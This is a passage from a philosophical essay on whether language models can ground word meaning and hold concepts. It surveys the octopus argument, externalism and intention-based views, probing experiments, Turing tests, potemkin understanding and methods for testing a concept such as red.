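Bender and Koller make the same point about programming languages. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no information about what the programs do when they run, could not learn to run one. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests stating what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. The same should apply to anything that can itself appear in text, such as the spelling of a word or the hex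 code of a colour. Because coconuts cannot appear in text, a model trained only on text can at best learn what people write about them.

### Reference as an optional part of meaning

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus story assumes reference is what matters for meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although there is no such thing. They can also reason that the king of San Francisco would presumably live in the Presidio. Even when a word seems to refer to an ordinary object, its reference may depend on how it relates to other words.

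Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has thought of every possibility in advance, but we can recognise these as stamps because we know, roughly, that a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. They conclude that the relations among "stamp", "payment", "letter" and "delivery" determine what counts as a stamp. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. On this view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew it was H2O.

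The example shows that a person can have a concept without having met, or even imagined, most of the things it refers to. It also shows that we can learn what one word refers to from other words, but not that we could learn what every word refers to this way. Someone who uses the definition to recognise a glass stamp can already recognise a letter, but the octopus can't. If it looked up "letter", it would only find more words that it can't connect to things, which is the problem Harnad compares to a merry-go-round.

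Piantadosi and Hill also assume some of what is in dispute. They argue that since nobody has considered every possible stamp, reference cannot determine the concept of a stamp. But the reference of "stamp" includes the stamps that nobody has considered, so their opponents can accept the example. Like Bender and Koller, Piantadosi and Hill rely on a theory of meaning when they call relations between concepts the defining aspects of meaning. Even if that theory is right, the long-arm reading of conceptual role includes what people do with actual coconuts, so on that reading the octopus would lack much of the role as well as the reference.

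They argue more convincingly that text contains more information about the world than it might seem to. They compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movement of the Moon. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. A network can therefore learn a structure that depends on something missing from its data. This doesn't show whether any of the network's states refers to zinc.

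### Functions and borrowed concepts

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that what a system represents depends on what the system is for. On his account, a state represents a patient's skin as red, for example, only if its function is to carry that information. The parts of a designed system get their functions from the function of the whole, so we can often infer what the system represents from the information it needs to do its job.

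Butlin applied this to GPT-3, a 2020 model that OpenAI had trained only to continue text, which required information about which words tend to follow which. Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not rashes. It could answer some trivia questions, such as who was king of England before John, but it could do so by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin thinks that using such a model to answer medical questions wouldn't change what it represents, because that depends only on the functions for which somebody made or modified it, just as using a shoe as a hammer wouldn't explain the shoe's shape.

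Butlin contrasted GPT-3 with an imagined chatbot designed to assess patients. This chatbot would need to keep track of whether a patient had a red patch on her calf or a swelling that was getting worse. It would succeed only if it was right about the patient, even though it received all its information as text. He therefore thought that such a chatbot could represent rashes.

He used social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the word, to explain how the chatbot could also share our concept of a rash. Putnam, who introduced the idea in the 1970s, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the difference. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis for a similar reason.

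Philosophers explain this borrowing in different ways, and Butlin argues that a chatbot could do it on any of the main accounts. Some say the borrower must defer to people who know more. If a chatbot called a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo and a user corrected it, the chatbot could change how it used the word. Others say people use one another's reports to keep track of things. Someone who doesn't know a curlew's call can learn that a curlew is nearby from a friend who does, and a chatbot could similarly learn about headaches from patients. Its conception of a headache would be unusual, since it would have excellent textbook knowledge without ever having felt one.

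Putnam did not extend his view to machines limited to conversation. He argued in 1981 that they could not refer to things because they had no direct dealings with them. His ignorance about elms was also much narrower than a chatbot's, because he had seen plenty of trees. Social externalism shows that a speaker can borrow the reference of many words, but its usual examples don't show that a speaker could do so for every word.

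*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections people have already made between words and the world. The models add nothing to these connections and lose some of them when they make things up. An externalist can reply that Putnam referred to elms even though he, too, added nothing to anyone's ability to identify them.

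Butlin's contrast is less clear for today's chatbots, which start as text predictors and then go through posttraining. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, explains why posttraining could matter. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A system that outputs "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to give true answers, but not if its task is only to predict text, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

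When people rate a model's answers during posttraining, they tend to prefer true ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, argue that this preference can give a model a function that concerns the world as well as text. But facts affect the model this way only as far as the raters know or check them. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer.

### The argument from intentions

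Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model can borrow meanings. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions, so whatever a model writes is meaningless.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners can see the cricket bat and could easily give her words a true meaning. Her intention seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to unambiguous words, because any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and something about the speaker must settle which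 one she is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat".

They give several reasons why a model lacks even this kind of intention. Its tokens often don't match meaningful parts of words. The word "bat" has the same vector whether the subject is mammals or cricket. Training teaches the model which tokens follow which, and the same kind of network could just as well learn from sequences of amino acids.

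The point about vectors is true only of a word's initial vector. Because of attention, the state that leads a model to write "bat" in a story about a cave can differ from the one that leads it to write "bat" in a report on a cricket match. This looks much like Sita's case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Sita's concept is about bats, whereas the model's state is not about anything. But whether the model's state is about anything is the original question about grounding, so their argument gives no independent reason for a negative answer.

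Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to externalists. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen describe a case like this one. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because the name had a history of use before it reached the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a borrower must intend to use a name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not referring to the emperor.

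Lucy and the owner of the aardvark named Napoleon differ observably in how they respond to correction. Lucy will withdraw her claim if her teacher explains that Gödel proved the theorem, but the owner will keep saying that Napoleon eats ants even when somebody tells him about the emperor's diet. We can test whether a model accepts correction as Lucy does. If it does, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain what else the intention to defer involves.

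In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose explaining what an AI system's words refer to without appealing to human-like intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe their view, a name in an AI system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of the information in the training data came from a famous boxer, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that gives each name one referent. A theory that took account of how the model's state varies with context might avoid it.

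Others compare a language model to a photocopier, which produces meaningful pages without intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning only because the copier preserves her text. They argue that a model is not sensitive to meaning by imagining a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on text in that language would be identical to one trained on English text if both texts had the same statistics.

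An externalist should expect this result. Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people call "water" is not H2O. A person on Earth and her double there could have matching brains and still refer to different liquids. If so, two identical models could also refer to different things because they had learned from different communities.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots, but think readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant accidentally left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. However, an ant's trail could give correct directions only by accident, while a model can usually give correct directions across New York because it learned from people who were writing about New York. This difference makes the comparison with the ant much weaker, though it doesn't prove that the model's words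 have a meaning of their own.

### Anchors in experiments with text-trained models

Some older experiments tested how much of the world's structure a model could learn from text, and how few anchors it would need to connect that structure to things. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. As Williams recounts, they gave the models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and measured how similar the resulting internal states were. These similarities modestly matched those between the colours themselves in LAB coordinates, and the match was unlikely to be due to chance.

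Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested anchors more directly at about the same time. They gave models a few examples linking a word such as "left" to a position in a grid, then tested them on related words such as "right". They ran a similar test with colours. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 correctly applied some words it had seen no examples of. Piantadosi and Hill take this to suggest that the model already had the right relations and needed only a few examples to connect them to the world. However, the "world" in this experiment was written as text, so the model had not connected "left" to anything it could see or touch.

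GPT-4 later matched human colour judgements much more closely than these early results did, but the results are not directly comparable because GPT-4 had also learned from images.

Williams points out that a match with the colours could be a side effect of learning the pattern of the words. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar sentences, so a model that captures how the words pattern will also capture some of the pattern of the colours. He argues that a structural match can make a model's states represent the world only if the model uses the match to perform a task successfully.

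The standard example is the rat's "place cells", each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so their connections resemble a map. On one theory, a rat uses these connections to plan a short route, and finds its way because they match the layout of its surroundings. If so, the match helps explain why the cells represent places.

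A match counts in this way only if the system's processing responds to the relevant internal relations and the system's success depends on the match. Distances among the states of a frog's brain could happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help the frog catch flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models respond to relations between their internal states. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a vector to its state, which moved the answer from "Poland" towards "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the state for China, the answer could move to "Beijing". The intervention often made the right capital more probable without making it the model's answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

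Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether a model succeeds because its internal activity matches the world. In two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, they found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they shifted the activity for a city away from the city's true position, the model became much worse at saying which country the city was in. Shifting it towards the true position helped only slightly.

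This is what we would expect if the models used an internal map. But Chen and colleagues did not compare this explanation with a rival one, that the models used the pattern of which place names occur together in text. That pattern can differ from the geography, since people probably mention Sydney more often than Canberra when they write about Australia. Williams suggests changing a model's states to fit either the geography or the word pattern more closely, and seeing which change helps more. He adds that these two models were pure text predictors, so in his view the experiment should have measured how probable their answers were as text, rather than how accurate they were.

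More recently, Wu, Ma and colleagues looked for the mechanism that connects words to a situation and found it mainly in the models' middle layers (*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, 2025). Parts of the attention mechanism gathered information about the surroundings from the input, and the model used this information to predict words. This also happened in dialogue that included images, and in two kinds of modern network, but not in an older kind. The study provides evidence that models use information about a situation when they choose words, though it did not measure how many anchors they need.

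### What images and tools change

Many systems are no longer limited to text. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post about their paper that language models now more often handle images and work as part of systems that use tools.

Bender and Koller's argument did not cover such systems. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and claimed only that text alone, or text with a separate set of unlabelled photographs, would not be enough. One of their tests was to show a model a picture and ask how many of the dogs were jumping. Models trained on pictures with captions can answer such questions. They can also pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could not do.

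Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that learning from images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learns from captioned pictures gives similar vectors to the word "coconut" and to photographs of coconuts because they occur together in its data. They do not think this association is enough to make the vectors refer to coconuts. In their view, the vectors must also have the right causal connection to the world and a training history that gave them the function of carrying information about it. Images seem to help with the causal connection, since the shape of a coconut affects a photograph without anyone describing it.

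Tools let a system act on the things its words refer to. SayCan, a 2022 system that Williams mentions, connected a language model to a robot. When someone asked for help with a spilled drink, it could find a sponge, pick it up and clean up the spill. Other systems act on software, and Bender and Koller list bank accounts and computer file systems among the things outside language that people talk about. If a user asks a model to delete a particular file and it deletes the right one, it has connected the file's name to the file.

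Butlin's argument also applies more easily to these systems than to GPT-3, because their tasks go beyond producing text. If developers reward a model in training only when the file is actually gone, rather than when its report sounds convincing, its success no longer depends on what a human rater believes.

The text-only premise therefore fails more clearly for some words than for others. A system in 2026 might be able to open and delete files, but see coconuts only in photographs and know about headaches only from what people write. This year's results on free associations with abstract words also suggest that a model with access to images won't necessarily use them the way people use their senses.

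Ana could now show a model photographs of her two buckets, or let it read a thermometer in each, and ask which water is "icy".

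## Testing a concept by what a system does with it

If the model points to the right bucket, it may have the concept of icy water, or it may only have learned that the word "icy" goes with pictures of floating cubes. How much Ana can conclude from this one correct answer depends on how easily a system without the concept could have given it.

### Passing as human

The best-known behavioural test of a machine lets the tester choose the questions. In 1950 Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera recount in *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), and he proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart.

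Language models can now pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges mistook each of three suitably prompted AI systems for the human at least half the time. They say this raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish. In May 2026 they had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 side by side. Of these judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The model passed by the researchers' criterion, since the judges did no better than chance, but 36 verdicts are too few to rule out some skill. Judges who are right two-thirds of the time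 in the long run could have done this badly through bad luck.

The format also matters. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test in which 17 people and 19 models talked in groups and judged one another. It is the only one of these experiments to use groups.

Participants in the groups sometimes took models for people, but they could still pick up signs of who was human.

A pass would tell Ana little about whether a model has the concept of red, or any other concept. Many people have never heard of game theory, so a model that can't answer a judge's question about it can still seem human. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for the game, and these allowed it to forget details and answer evasively. A model that lacked a concept could therefore dodge questions about it without seeming less human, and a model with an expert's grasp of it would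 do better to hide its expertise.

Judges also paid a lot of attention to style. One judge compared two answers about what advice the writer would give their ten-year-old self, and chose the one with a missing comma and a colloquial verb. In 23 rounds, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In principle, a machine could pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table.

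Narrower versions of the game make it easier to see where a system differs from people. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) divided imitation into six tasks, including word association and estimating colours, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. But the judges were still deciding whether an answer looked human, so a wrong answer could pass.

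### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers can usually tell whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions about it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people and why it might not work for models.

They start with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X includes possible definitions and poems that might or might not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

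f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to every string that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might have, including the mistaken ones.

People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A teacher can therefore choose questions that expose the usual mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that no human can answer correctly without having the concept. Formally, if F_h is the set of ways humans might interpret the concept and f\* is the correct interpretation, a keystone is a smallest set S for which any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on S must be f\* itself.

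Suppose there were only two ways for people to misunderstand haikus, and a model had a third:

| Interpretation | Accepts the 5-7-5 definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | No | Yes |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition is a keystone here because both people who misunderstand haikus get it wrong. The model gets it right but then accepts a poem that is not a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call a case like this poem a potemkin, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside.

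They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong, because a keystone would also work if models had strange misunderstandings of their own, as long as each led to a wrong answer on the keystone. In the table, the question about the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone for people too, and the model fails it.

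Teachers have long experience of how students go wrong, but nobody has comparable experience with models. The abstract of a January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, a tester cannot safely assume that a question that exposes people's misunderstandings will also expose a model's.

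### Models that can define a concept and misuse it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, came out in 2024 and early 2025. The experiment had four parts:

1. Each model defined each concept. The definition served as the keystone, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.
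2. The model classified examples, for instance by deciding whether two words were a slant rhyme, a near rhyme such as "worm" and "swarm".
3. It generated an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and containing the word "gravity".
4. It edited an example so that the concept applied to it or ceased to apply.

The researchers then calculated a "potemkin rate", the rate of mistakes on concepts the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

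The 0.55 for classification is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 27.5%. Someone who guesses yes or no will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for this task to make 1 stand for pure guessing. They did not double the other two rates, so models gave wrong answers in about 40% of those cases.

Some of the mistakes are hard to reconcile with understanding. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. It recognised this when asked about the result.

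Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict more widely. They had nine models generate examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, to classify what it had produced. On a scale where 0 means a model's classifications always matched what it had been asked to generate and 1 means they matched no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. The two low-scoring models were trained to reason at length before answering, which may have helped, although some models without that training also scored fairly low.

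DeepSeek-R1's answers were therefore consistent with each other almost every time, yet its potemkin rates were 0.47 for classifying, 0.39 for generating and 0.52 for editing. It may have interpreted the concepts consistently but wrongly, or the tasks may have measured something besides the concepts.

The tasks may not be a fair test of understanding. The researchers did not measure how often people who could define the concepts make the same mistakes. They gave examples of errors that they thought such people would not make, but some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no number repeated and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse). A student who understands Pareto optimality might still get this wrong. In game theory, two of the models failed every generation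 task, though each model had only one attempt per concept.

The right answer was sometimes a matter of judgement too. For the biases, models had to decide whether a Reddit post showed, for example, catastrophizing, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. Six of the seven models had their highest classification rates on these posts. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in game theory, where the definitions are exact.

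A single definition may also be a poor keystone, since students often recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and simulated longer keystones, which added correct classifications to the definition. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. But their standard was strict. A model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

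In a separate, automated test, models answered new questions and then graded their own answers. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, again on a doubled scale, and the researchers regard this as a lower bound. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. The researchers count this as a misunderstanding by the model as judge. It could equally be a reasoning slip by a system that knows what a third cousin is, much as people lose count of generations.

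The experiment is good evidence that these models could often define a concept without reliably using it. It is weaker evidence that they lacked the concepts, and its exact rates may not hold for the models of 2026. The closest result for recent models, the one on free associations with abstract words, suggests that a gap between knowing a concept and using it remains, though free association is a much looser task than recognising a haiku.

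### How much a pass is worth

The same pass can be strong evidence about Ben and weak evidence about a model. Suppose Ana thinks a speaker is equally likely to have a concept or to lack it, and that 95% of speakers who have it would pass her test. Let q be the proportion of speakers without the concept who would pass anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a speaker who passes has the concept is

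(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

If only 2% of people without the concept would pass, a pass makes it 98% likely that Ben has it. If half of the models without the concept would pass, a pass raises Ana's estimate that a model has it only from 50% to 66%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of q for models. It is probably high for definitions, because models are trained on so many of them.

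More tests help if they are independent. If a model without the concept had a separate 50% chance of passing each of five tests, passing all five would make it 96% likely that the model had the concept. But a model that has memorised a textbook may pass five questions from it for the same reason, and then the last four passes add almost no evidence. Ana needs tests that a system without the concept would have to pass in different ways.

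A failure is informative in both cases, lowering the probability on the same assumptions to 5% for Ben and 9% for the model. These figures assume that speakers with the concept nearly always pass, which may not hold if the payoff tables were too hard.

### Using the concept in different tasks

Descartes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera describe two tests that he thought would expose any machine built to look human. The machine would be unable to reply appropriately to everything people said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, even if it did others better than people, and these failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. He was apparently wrong about replying, but testing a system on many tasks is still a good idea.

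The tasks used to test a single concept should require different abilities. Defining a haiku, recognising one, writing one and repairing a broken one all depend on knowing the syllable pattern, but a memorised definition is enough only for the first. If a system uses the same concept for all four and has it wrong, its mistakes should be consistent across the tasks, as they would be for a person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables. Scattered mistakes suggest that the system isn't using the concept for every task, or that it is using it carelessly.

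### Recombining concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans, who objected to Quine's odd translations of "gavagai", also gave the classic statement of the requirement that a thinker be able to recombine concepts. According to his generality constraint (1982), a thinker who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a creature might meet this condition only weakly. An animal that can think of a green fruit and a blue bug might be able to think of a blue fruit only when it sees one, and might be unable to do anything useful with the thought. A creature meets the condition more fully if it can form new combinations without a prompt from its surroundings.

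A language model can easily write "the lime is red", so the sentence alone shows very little about its concept of red. Ana should check what the model does with the combination. She could tell it that a shop sells red limes and blue strawberries, then ask which would be harder to find in a bowl of cherries. To answer, the model has to set aside the usual colours of both fruits and reason from the new ones. If it fails, she should try other fruits before concluding that its concept of red is at fault, since the problem might be its concept of cherries.

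### New cases and contamination

Another advantage of strange combinations is that the answers are probably not in the model's training data. When test questions, or close copies of them, appear in that data, the model has an unfair advantage, which researchers call contamination. This is especially likely with exams written for people, because the questions and answers are often online.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting poems from competitions held after each model's training data ended. A model can't have seen these poems, though it will have seen many like them. Similarly, a new photograph of an ordinary tomato is hardly a new case. A glass postage stamp is a better test of the concept of a stamp than a new picture of a stamp with the Queen's head on it.

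Publishing a test can also spoil it for later models. Testers can avoid this by keeping some questions private or by making new ones each time.

### Changing the words

Psychologists often test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the standard story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recounts Michal Kosinski's report that GPT-4 solved such tasks about as well as a six-year-old. Other researchers found that subtly rephrasing or translating the story made models fail tasks they had passed. In a 2025 study of moral judgements, even changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" could alter a model's answers.

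A tester should vary a question both in ways that leave the right answer the same, such as calling Sally "Priya", and in ways that change it. If the box is made of glass and stands in plain view, for example, Sally will probably look there. A system that relies on the familiar wording may answer correctly when only the name changes and still say "the basket" when the box is transparent.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera cite evidence that the wording and order of questions also influence people's philosophical judgements. In their own study, a model impersonated more than 500 physicists and philosophers, and its answers were more coherent than the real people's answers. Ana should therefore compare a model's consistency with people's, not with perfect consistency, and should not treat unusual consistency as proof of understanding.

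### Looking inside the system

A system could pass all of these tests and still have nothing inside it that functions as a concept of red. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked for such internal concepts by borrowing the unit test from programming, which checks that one small part of a program works as intended. They wrote four such tests, based on Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts.

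They used pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes, with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. A "dax", for instance, was always arranged horizontally. Five image-recognition networks learned to name the classes, and the researchers tested each network as follows:

- **Grounding.** They changed one relevant feature of a picture, such as the shape, and kept everything else the same. The network's answer should change to the name of the new class.
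- **Reuse.** They trained a simple detector to find "horizontal" in the network's internal states for some classes, then applied it to classes it had not seen. It should work there too, if the network represents "horizontal" in the same way each time.
- **Modularity.** They removed "horizontal" from an internal state. The shape and the type of edge should remain.
- **Causation.** After the removal, the network should do no better than chance on names that depend on the layout, and as well as before on the others.

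The networks did well on grounding, reuse and modularity, but the researchers could not show that the internal concepts caused the answers. This may be because their tool removed only the most obvious trace of a concept, so the network could have relied on whatever was left.

These tests from 2022 were small and used image networks, and their concepts were in effect lists of features. Researchers have since run causal tests on language models. The 2024 experiment on capital cities gives some evidence that these models answer using reusable internal parts, although the intervention did not always work.

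Lovering and Pavlick also gave their task to 150 people, whose majority answers matched the intended names 63% of the time. People often confused "gix" with "gip" because they could hardly see the difference between clean and fuzzy edges. A tester who had not looked at which names people confused might have wrongly concluded that they lacked a concept.

### An order for testing one concept

Ana could test a model's concept of red in the following order. The early tests are easy to run, and each later test checks for a failure that the earlier ones could miss.

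| Test | Example | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain | Say what follows from a thing's being red, and which colours are close to it | The system lacks even common knowledge about red |
| 2. Apply to new cases | Sort new photographs that include unusual red things and some brown and orange ones | It can talk about red but misapplies the word |
| 3. Produce, edit and check | Make a picture of a red object, recolour it, then judge both pictures in a new conversation | It recognises red but cannot use the concept, or it contradicts itself |
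| 4. Recombine | Find the red limes among the cherries | It knows only the usual combinations |
| 5. Reword | Change the question once so that the answer stays the same, and once so that it changes | It responds to familiar wording |
| 6. Correct | Point out a mistake, then ask about similar cases | It repeats the correction without changing how it uses the word |
| 7. Intervene | Alter the internal state that seems to represent red | It reaches its answers by some other route |

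Ana should try the first six tests on people before using them on a model. If people who plainly have the concept often fail one of them, that test is measuring something else. She should also find out why a system failed. A blind woman may share the concept of red but cannot sort the photographs, and neither can a model that accepts only text. Ana can still give them the tests that need no pictures and let them use a device that names colours.

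## The dispute over linguistic competence in language models

A model that gives a wrong answer about red limes may have misread the question. Tests of a single concept usually assume that the system can understand the sentences in them, but some critics deny that language models can. These critics often conflate three charges: that models repeat patterns of words without meaning anything, that they do not know the grammar of the languages they write, and that they do not comprehend what they read. A critic could be right about one charge and wrong about the others. For example, an actor who has memorized a Finnish speech can produce perfect grammar without understanding a word, and a tourist may understand a Finnish menu but order from it in terrible grammar.

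### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender, who had helped devise the octopus story, wrote a paper with Timnit Gebru and two others that called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random). They meant that it strings words together according to how words combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. The paper was mostly about the problems with very large models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb, but the phrase became shorthand for the view that models only echo text.

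It is easy to check whether a language model copies its training data word for word. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank et al., 2023) cites a study of GPT-2's output, which found that runs of up to four words often appeared in the training data but most longer runs were new. This rules out wholesale copying, but novelty is easy to achieve. A far simpler program, which chose each word from the text of *Moby Dick* based only on the previous two, produced a new sentence that began "The meaning of life is gulped and gone".

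What a model relies on when it combines words matters more. In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, van Dijk (2025) gives the example of completing "The capital city of the Netherlands is". Researchers have found that models' internal states reflect how words group into phrases, such as "of the Netherlands" with "the capital city", although nobody trained the models to do this. Van Dijk adds that his argument does not depend on models really understanding anything. It counters the claim that models only echo, but not the claim that their words lack meaning, which is part of the dispute about grounding. The charges about grammar and comprehension are easier to test because they predict particular mistakes.

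### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Ben might say "The key to the drawers are on the table" when he is tired, because "drawers" is closer to the verb than "key". If he corrects himself when he hears it, he already knew the rule. Memory limits performance too. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatical, but most readers have to work out that the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack.

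Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a model may perform well without the underlying competence, for instance by memorising answers, and may also make mistakes despite having it. They warn that anyone who blames a failure on something other than a lack of competence needs independent evidence, since otherwise no failure would count against competence. They add that researchers rarely supply such evidence even for people. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites some for models, in research showing that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

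### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right. An English speaker with formal competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", and knows that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some sense of what other people are thinking.

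Mahowald and colleagues base the division on evidence about the human brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. Some people with severe aphasia after a stroke have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a system must be good at thinking because it is good at language, or bad at language because it is bad at thinking.

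They thought models had largely mastered formal competence in English but had patchy functional competence. Part of their evidence comes from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear preferred the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Models could also handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics is better too.

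The concept of red involves both formal and functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and how they combine as formal competence, but general conceptual knowledge as functional. Someone needs formal competence to understand the phrase "red limes", and functional competence to realise that red limes would be hard to find among cherries. A high score for grammar is therefore little evidence that a model shares the concept.

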